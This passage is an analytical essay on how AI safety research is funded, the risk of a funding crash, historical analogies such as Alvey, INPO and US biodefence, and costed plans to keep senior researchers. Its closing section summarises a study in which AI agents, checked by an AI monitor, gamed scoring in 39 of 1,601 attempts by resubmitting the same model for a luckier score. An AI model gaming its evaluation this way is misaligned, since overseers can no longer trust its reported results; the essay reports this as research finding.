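Some companies also fund outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. Manifund reports that the forum had distributed most of the money by the end of 2025, has named no new recipients in 2026 and now appears to be winding the fund down. So an industry programme can end even when AI companies are growing quickly. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years, but computing time can't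 pay salaries. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for free access to their models.

The largest possible source of new money is the personal wealth of AI companies' founders and staff. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the pledges would have been worth about $37.8 billion, almost ten times what Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, had given away in its history.

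Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger's projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. It covers giving to every cause, and the donors have not said how much will go to AI safety. Stan mainly argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their share prices.

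### Government money

Large public programmes helped to revive AI research in the 1980s, but government grants for AI safety are now much smaller than Coefficient's. One of the main British funders is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that the project had more than £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 research projects in eight countries. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

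OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences are also backers, so if AI companies ran short of money, the government would have less to give to outside researchers. The institute is part of a government department, so ministers could shrink it in a spending review, much as Lord Young did with joint research after Alvey. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has also joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others in a funding call worth up to $10 million for research on how AI systems behave in groups. Those awards will last one or two years.

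In the United States, DARPA is once again paying universities for AI research. Its AI Forge programme, run with the National Science Foundation, supports work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Second-round awards are about $1.5 million each and last only one year. The programme also involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. Leicht's *The Flood* calls CAISI "embattled" and describes a draft law that would strengthen it and give it more money. Congress has not passed the bill, so CAISI cannot rely on that support.

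### How much more the field can use

A few years ago, safety funders had trouble finding enough good projects. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had too few staff to judge proposals. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough.

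Since then, the number of good applications has grown. Zvi (2025), who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants three times, recalled in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021. He found plenty in 2024, and by 2025 many of the good ones had grown too large for the fund to support.

Small applicants are now unlikely to get funding. Grantmaking.ai, a programme hosted by Manifund, had $1 million to give away in 2026. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or about 6 per cent. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed applications got nothing. The grants averaged about $30,000, so another $1.8 million would have funded the remaining endorsed applications. Coefficient committed about that much every four hours in August. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them, funded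 eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

These projects went without money mainly because a few people have to choose among many proposals. By Manifund's figures, the 140 grant staff are responsible for an average of $13 million each in 2026. Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its work and expects to keep turning down good proposals. In response, it has reduced the number of people who must approve a grant and made larger grants, which suits established groups better than newcomers.

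Other funders have struggled to expand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications recommended by evaluators had not gone forward. Alvey's office had the same kind of trouble in its first year.

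Experienced researchers are scarce too. The number of people in AI safety grew by about 40 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. Coefficient's yearly commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, twice the growth SERC managed in four years. Judging by the supervisor model, a field that grew only by training its own students probably could not keep up with either rate. Coefficient encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and offer higher salaries, so some of the increase will not fund additional researchers.

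Another answer is to hire people from other fields. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, is starting an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for him 12 days after their first conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported that the institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for September 2027. They will already know how to do research, but many will have to learn a new subject at the same time, with few experienced colleagues to guide them.

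The shortage also affects policy work. Leicht argues that only a few advocacy groups in Washington can use the money that AI employees may soon offer, and that giving it all to those groups would provoke a political backlash.

### The collapse of FTX

The field has already lost one large donor suddenly. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, which ended the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* reported that Longview had received $17.9 million from the fund. The article, a hostile piece in a student newspaper, does not specify how much of the money was for AI.

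Longview survived the collapse and directed more than $75 million across all its causes in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still gave $33 million in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and small groups, kept giving $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. AI safety's workforce nearly tripled in the three years after the collapse. These totals can hide small groups that closed and people who left when they lost their grants.

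If AI companies lost most of their value, the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and staff, and Moskovitz would all lose money at the same time, and the companies might also cut their own safety teams. The collapse of FTX in 2022 is a poor guide to such a crash because the field's largest donor was still able to give.

### What would go first

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a crash is. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) sought comments from about five people on the chance that the leading AI companies would lose roughly 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude had estimated 10 per cent and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth in AI.

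Safety funding could still matter after a crash, because a price war could destroy AI companies' profits while their systems kept improving, and people would go on using existing systems. One commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. But this would be right only if the companies' share prices and the danger from their systems always fell together.

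Even a return to 2025 funding levels would cause damage. The total from the funders in the table would fall by about 70 per cent. The field would still have far more money than it did a few years ago, but many groups have since hired staff and made plans based on larger budgets.

Redwood and Epoch have grants that last until about 2028 and 2029, so they would have some time to find other donors or shrink gradually. Newcomers would be much more vulnerable. By November 2026 the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people changing careers to work on AI safety or on protection against biological threats. Someone who had just left a job to take one of these grants could find that nobody was hiring when it ran out. The small projects that already compete for a few places in each funding call would probably lose funding early too, because their grants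 are short and take funders as much time as larger ones.

Independent groups such as Redwood, METR and Epoch also lack the permanent university posts and teaching income that helped British AI researchers after 1973. They are closer to the Turing Institute, which depended on a few customers and sponsors.

A stock market crash would not by itself end government programmes such as AI Forge or the UK AI Security Institute, and ministers might even keep them going because private money had gone. A loss of political interest could end them even while AI shares were rising. Safety researchers would have the most trouble if both happened within a year or two, as happened to British AI in 1988, when ministers cut the national programme and the Ministry of Defence turned to military research.

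## How AI safety programmes could stay ready to grow again

British AI survived its decade of scarce funding largely because university posts, teaching income and general computing grants happened to keep a few groups together. AI safety research has less of this protection, so its funders would have to prepare for a downturn, and for a revival that might never come, while they still had money.

### The cost of keeping thirty supervisors

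Imperial, Edinburgh, Sussex and Cambridge could take on new projects in 1983 because they still had senior staff and students. The equivalent for AI safety would be a core of experienced researchers whose jobs do not depend on the next grant. Permanent university posts would be the most secure. A funder could also pay for ten-year contracts at independent groups, or give those groups an endowment.

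If a fund paid $300,000 a year per researcher for salary and overheads, keeping 30 more senior researchers in the field through a ten-year downturn would cost $9 million a year, or $90 million in total. That total is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

The supervisor model gives a rough estimate of the fund's effect. In that model, a field that had shrunk from 100 supervisors to 25 took 14 years to recover. With 30 more supervisors, the field would start from 55 and recover in six years, eight years sooner.

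This result assumes that the 30 researchers keep training students. If they only did research, recovery would take nine years and the fund would save five years. At the model's training rate, they would have about 24 students between them. Supporting those students at $100,000 a year each would cost another $24 million over the decade.

The benefit also depends on the chance that interest returns. For example, a 50 per cent chance of saving eight years gives an expected saving of four years. The table shows the cost per expected year saved.

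| Chance that interest returns | With students ($114 million to save eight years) | Without students ($90 million to save five years) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Certain | $14 million | $18 million |
| 50% | $29 million | $36 million |
| 25% | $57 million | $72 million |
| 10% | $143 million | $180 million |

Paying for students is therefore better value however likely a revival is. Whether either plan is worthwhile depends on how much money a revival would bring. The main philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.9 billion in 2026. If a revival brought that much every year, and a shortage of supervisors wasted a twentieth of it, the loss would be about $95 million a year. Avoiding eight years of such losses would justify spending $114 million if the chance of a revival was above roughly 15 per cent. A revival a tenth as large would not justify the cost even if it was certain, unless the research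 done in the meantime, including the 300 years of senior researchers' time the fund would have paid for, was valuable in itself.

Some of the 30 might have stayed in the field anyway, and if half would have, the fund would save only three years. A core group also preserves the subjects its members know. Edinburgh's skill with Prolog suited the plans of the early 1980s, but Alvey's research clubs had no place for neural networks, which were about to return. A core made up only of specialists in today's language models could be just as badly matched to the systems of 2036. Funders could spread the posts over several subjects, though each subject would then have fewer supervisors.

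### Plans, contacts, partners and tools

Participants at the Abingdon workshop could draft a £250 million programme in January 1982 because many of them already knew what they wanted to do. AI safety researchers could keep a similar plan up to date, setting out what the field would do with $50 million, $200 million or $1 billion. The plan would need to list the groups ready to start, the number of newcomers each could supervise and the computing power they required. If ten researchers each spent about five weeks a year on it, the work would take the equivalent of one full-time post. They would probably favour their own subjects, as the academics who planned the IKBS programme did, and they would have to revise the plan often because AI changes so quickly.

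A plan is more useful when the people who write it know the officials who might pay for it. Brian Oakley, Laurence Clarke and David Thomas already understood SERC when they began seeking much more money. Safety groups could lend researchers for two years at a time to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, ARIA or DARPA. Keeping two people on loan would cost $600,000 a year, and the field would lose their research. Volunteers might be hard to find, since SERC could not persuade any prominent academic to direct the IKBS programme. Researchers on loan would also have a conflict of interest if their own groups applied for grants.

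Safety groups could also agree terms with their partners before a revival, to avoid the long negotiations that delayed some Alvey projects. They could sign standing agreements with AI companies about access to models, ownership of results and freedom to publish. Arranging these might take one person's full-time work, and a company could still cancel an agreement or go bankrupt. A group that relies on one company's models may also hesitate to criticise it.

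Software needs constant maintenance to stay useful, and outsiders have to be able to run it, as they could with Sussex's POPLOG. In AI safety, the equivalent software includes open-source tools for examining models, as well as sets of tests for particular kinds of misbehaviour. A team of five engineers could maintain a modest collection for $1.5 million a year. The tests would be harder to maintain than the tools, because a test that every new model passes is no longer useful for comparing their safety.

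The field's name is easy to change, but a new name can affect what gets funded, as Donald Michie complained about IKBS. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. "Security", "reliability" and "testing" may appeal to sponsors who dislike talk of catastrophe. Research on whether an AI system might deceive its makers fits all three terms, but work on how society should govern such systems fits them less easily.

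The table puts the annual costs together. The numbers of staff are illustrative, and computing would be extra.

| Measure | People | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Senior researchers | 30 | 9.0 |
| Their students | 24 | 2.4 |
| Software and tests | 5 | 1.5 |
| Researchers on loan to funding bodies | 2 | 0.6 |
| A costed plan | 1 | 0.3 |
| Agreements with partners | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 63 | 14.1 |

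The researchers and their students account for four-fifths of the total cost. One medium-sized funder could afford the other measures, but they would achieve little without people to carry out the plan and use the software.

### The American nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Governments funded AI in the 1980s because they wanted to get ahead of other countries, or at least not fall behind. A future programme with the same purpose might spend most of its money on making AI more capable. Funding for AI safety could instead revive after an accident, in which case the 1980s would be a poor guide to who would receive the money and how quickly they could use it. Two American cases suggest how a revival after an accident might work.

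In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within six to nine months, depending on the account, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at every American nuclear plant. Its main tasks were evaluating plants, training staff, analysing events and helping operators to improve, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011). Wallace, a former nuclear executive, also recalled that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. After a review by senior executives, the industry gave it more authority.

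INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers from other power companies to inspect each plant about every two years. It reports the results in person to the company's chief executive but does not make them public. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them.

INPO's president told the US commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill that a typical reactor now produced about 91 per cent of its maximum output, up from 63 per cent in the 1980s, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. The improvement took many years. By 1995 the median plant could produce 82.6 per cent of its maximum,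 and automatic shutdowns had fallen by almost 90 per cent since 1980, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996).

INPO's president had an obvious interest in giving INPO the credit. Higher output also raises a company's profits and is only indirect evidence of safety. Federal regulation changed at the same time as well. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treated the accident as a natural experiment because it caused a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. But the campaign group POGO, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, accused the federal regulator of letting serious safety problems go unfixed for years. If POGO was right, INPO may deserve more of the credit for the improvement, but the plants were also less safe than the industry's figures suggest.

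INPO could start quickly because the power companies already employed the people it needed. Its reviews had used about 13,000 experts by 2010. AI safety had only about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, so a similar system for AI would need engineers from the companies under review. INPO also had few organisations to deal with. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that American reactors were on 66 sites and belonged to 26 companies. There are even fewer leading AI developers, but they compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show their methods to a rival's staff. An agreement on lending reviewers and protecting confidential information would therefore be worth preparing before an accident.

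The accident also hurt the industry's prospects. Wallace counts 100 cancelled plants and no new licence for 32 years. INPO could carry on because the existing reactors still needed inspecting. Safety researchers who depend on AI companies for money could lose their funding if an accident ruined the companies as well as frightening the public.

### American biodefence after 2001

The second case involved far more public money. In autumn 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The government responded by greatly expanding research on defence against biological weapons. Much of the new money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. The table uses figures from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The budgets are in millions of dollars,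 and the 2005 grant numbers are estimates.

| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget | Biodefence research grants | Other budget | Other research grants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2001 | 42 | 95 | 1,999 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 190 | 2,153 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 491 | 2,445 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 741 | 2,542 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 887 | 2,646 | 3,280 |

The biodefence budget grew 38-fold in three years, far faster than British computing grants had under Alvey, but the number of biodefence research grants grew only about eightfold. Their average value rose from about $284,000 to $644,000 a year, yet the grants still made up less than a third of the 2004 budget.

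NIAID had no detailed plan for this money before the attacks. It convened its first expert panels in February 2002, which helped write a strategy and research agendas. The largest increase came in the 2003 budget, so NIAID had some time to prepare. This weakens the case for writing a plan before the event that triggers new funding, at least for a field with a large and well-funded institution. NIAID already had more than 3,000 grants and staff who knew how to manage them, whereas AI safety might have neither after a long downturn.

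The case for having allies inside funding bodies is stronger. NIAID said the government had been choosing between the NIH, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security to receive the money, and argued that academic microbiologists might have been left out if it had gone to another agency. NIAID was defending its own budget, but agencies do differ in whom they usually fund.

More than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter in March 2005 complaining that biodefence was taking money and people from more important research. They counted 497 grants for research on likely biological weapons since 2001, compared with 33 in the previous five years, and found fewer grants for work on other microbes. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) replied that the microbiologists had checked only four of the 30 review panels that handled such research, and had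 compared periods of different lengths. NIAID's budget for other research had grown by more than 50 per cent between 2000 and 2005.

NIAID expected that by 2005 it would support only 38 more grants outside biodefence than in 2001, and nearly 800 more within it. These figures are evidence against the charge that it cut other research, but they don't resolve the concern about where new researchers and ideas were going. Part of the difference arose because NIAID reclassified existing work. Before 2003 it had paid for work on anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget, and it then moved that work to the biodefence budget, which freed money for other grants.

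Biodefence funding also lasted longer than Alvey's. The US government turned sudden alarm into a long-term commitment, which Alvey's planners never managed. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, added up civilian spending by nine parts of the government. Excluding a special fund called BioShield, the total stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year from 2006 to 2013. In 2004, Congress had also provided $5.6 billion for BioShield to spend over ten years on developing and buying vaccines and medicines.

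Most biodefence programmes had broad purposes, which probably helped. Sell and Watson found that 88 per cent of the money proposed for 2014 was for programmes that also had other aims, such as preparing hospitals for disasters or studying natural diseases. These programmes had supporters who were not especially worried about terrorism. AI safety could look for similar allies by working on computer security and the reliability of ordinary software. But it would then be hard to tell how much of the money was reducing the original danger.

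Some of the money may have added to the risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) that several agencies had paid for laboratories to study dangerous microbes without first working out how many the country needed. GAO had reported in 2007 that the number of laboratories for the most dangerous microbes had risen from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. No agency was responsible for judging the combined risk. Accidents were rare but did happen, and in 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had carried out the anthrax attacks. GAO was still calling for an assessment of national needs four years after its audit, in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013).

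AI safety research can itself be hazardous. Researchers sometimes train models to misbehave in order to study the result, or help models use their full hacking ability in order to measure it. In a small field, people can watch such experiments fairly closely. If the field's budget grew 38-fold in three years, many newcomers would be running them, so anyone planning for rapid growth should also decide who will check the risks.

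### Saving money or spending it now

The most obvious objection to a reserve is that there may be too little time to use it. If AI became dangerous within a few years, money set aside for a revival in the 2030s would come too late, when it could have paid for research today.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool to study this choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital each year on reducing the risks from AGI, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent in 2022. In most cases their best schedule did 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only the income from investments.

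Spending has risen a great deal since then. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about a tenth of the assets in Good Ventures' latest available tax filing. The comparison is loose because Coefficient also has other donors, but it suggests that the largest funder is no longer saving too much by Cook and Corlouer's standard.

There is also a serious argument for donors to wait. A donor who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present can invest, earn a return and do more good later. Cook and Corlouer trace this view through earlier work by Philip Trammell, Michael Dickens and others. A donor who waits may also learn which kinds of research are most useful.

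Saved cash would be least valuable, however, if interest returned suddenly, because governments and new donors would bring plenty of money and the field would be short of people who could use it. This favours keeping supervisors in the field over saving cash. Long grants to good researchers would fund research now and keep people in the field if a downturn comes.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models all donors as a single group that chooses its spending once every ten years. This makes the calculation manageable, but a funding crash could begin and end between two decisions without appearing in the model.

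The reserve would also need to keep its value during the crash it was meant for. If a fund held $90 million in AI shares and their price fell by 80 per cent, it would have $18 million left, enough for two years of salaries at $9 million a year. A fund that earned 3 per cent a year above inflation from safer investments could pay those salaries for ten years from about $77 million.

### Whether large firms would take the money

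Even a successful revival might not do much for safety. AI companies could gain influence over the new programmes, as large electronics firms did over Alvey. They would be well placed to apply for public money and could use it for testing and security work they needed to do anyway. They could also relabel existing jobs as safety jobs, and outsiders would have trouble telling these from new ones. Total spending on "AI safety" could then rise sharply while independent research hardly grew.

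Such relabelling is difficult to measure, as the biodefence figures show. A grant for tuberculosis research may also help against a biological attack, just as a security test may reveal a dangerous flaw in an AI model. Sell and Watson warn that agencies had merged some biodefence programmes with others, which made biodefence funding look higher than it was.

A plan written before the revival could reduce the problem. It could reserve part of the money for independent groups, much as ESPRIT reserved a quarter of its budget for smaller projects. It could also require companies to publish results that their rivals could use, and put safety applications through the same review as other research. In 2004, NIAID funded 25.9 per cent of applications for biodefence grants and 23.5 per cent of applications for its other grants, so biodefence grants were not much easier to win.

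Strict rules make it harder to win political support for a programme. Ministers approved Alvey and ESPRIT partly because large companies asked for them, and companies may not lobby for a programme that gives them little. If an accident had turned the public against AI companies, politicians might need the companies' support less.

### Whether automated researchers could replace supervisors

Keeping 30 senior researchers for ten years would be a poor investment if AI systems could soon do their jobs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that AI systems might do part of those jobs. The automated researchers were Anthropic's Claude models, and two of the paper's three authors had Anthropic affiliations.

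They chose ten common faults in AI models, including deception, made-up claims and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a way to retrain a small model, described the method in a short paper, submitted its code to an AI monitor and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could read that result before trying again.

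The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scored 0.4 on a test and the retrained one scored 0.7, the method had closed half the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests of the same fault. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes the appropriate root. If a method made no progress on one of the tests, it therefore scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

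For each fault, the leading method improved the model's behaviour on another test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The retrained models did better in almost every case when an auditing program called Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that for deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid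 $150.

The contest was uneven because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead could be luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In a more direct test of whether the agents need supervisors, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no noticeable difference.

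AI agents challenge the plan for a core group. At $4 an hour, $90 million would pay for more than 250 agents working continuously for ten years, excluding the cost of the computers they use to train other models. If funding fell, a small team could use these agents to keep testing fixes, which once took dozens of assistants.

But the agents depended on existing work by people. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one run, the share of the gap it closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though this was a single comparison. The agents also tended to settle on methods already common in the literature. If people stopped publishing new ideas for ten years, the agents would have less to build on. The agents also needed several good tests for each fault, because improving on only one test did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose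 or build those tests and to revise them as models become more capable. Money spent on maintaining tests would therefore make automated research more useful.

Many important questions have no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could go wrong even if the AI doing it was not trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment work depends on judgements that are hard to check, so people and AI systems could overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that a new model was safe. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this danger by choosing faults they could measure, but they still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as their best came from cheating. An agent that tried harder to hide its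 cheating would need closer supervision.

Automation is therefore more likely to reduce the need for supervisors than to remove it. If it let one person do the work of two, the field in the model would need 50 supervisors instead of 100. A field with only 25 left would still take seven years to reach 50, while one that had kept the extra 30 would already have enough. Keeping the extra supervisors would save time unless automation let one person do the work of four or more.
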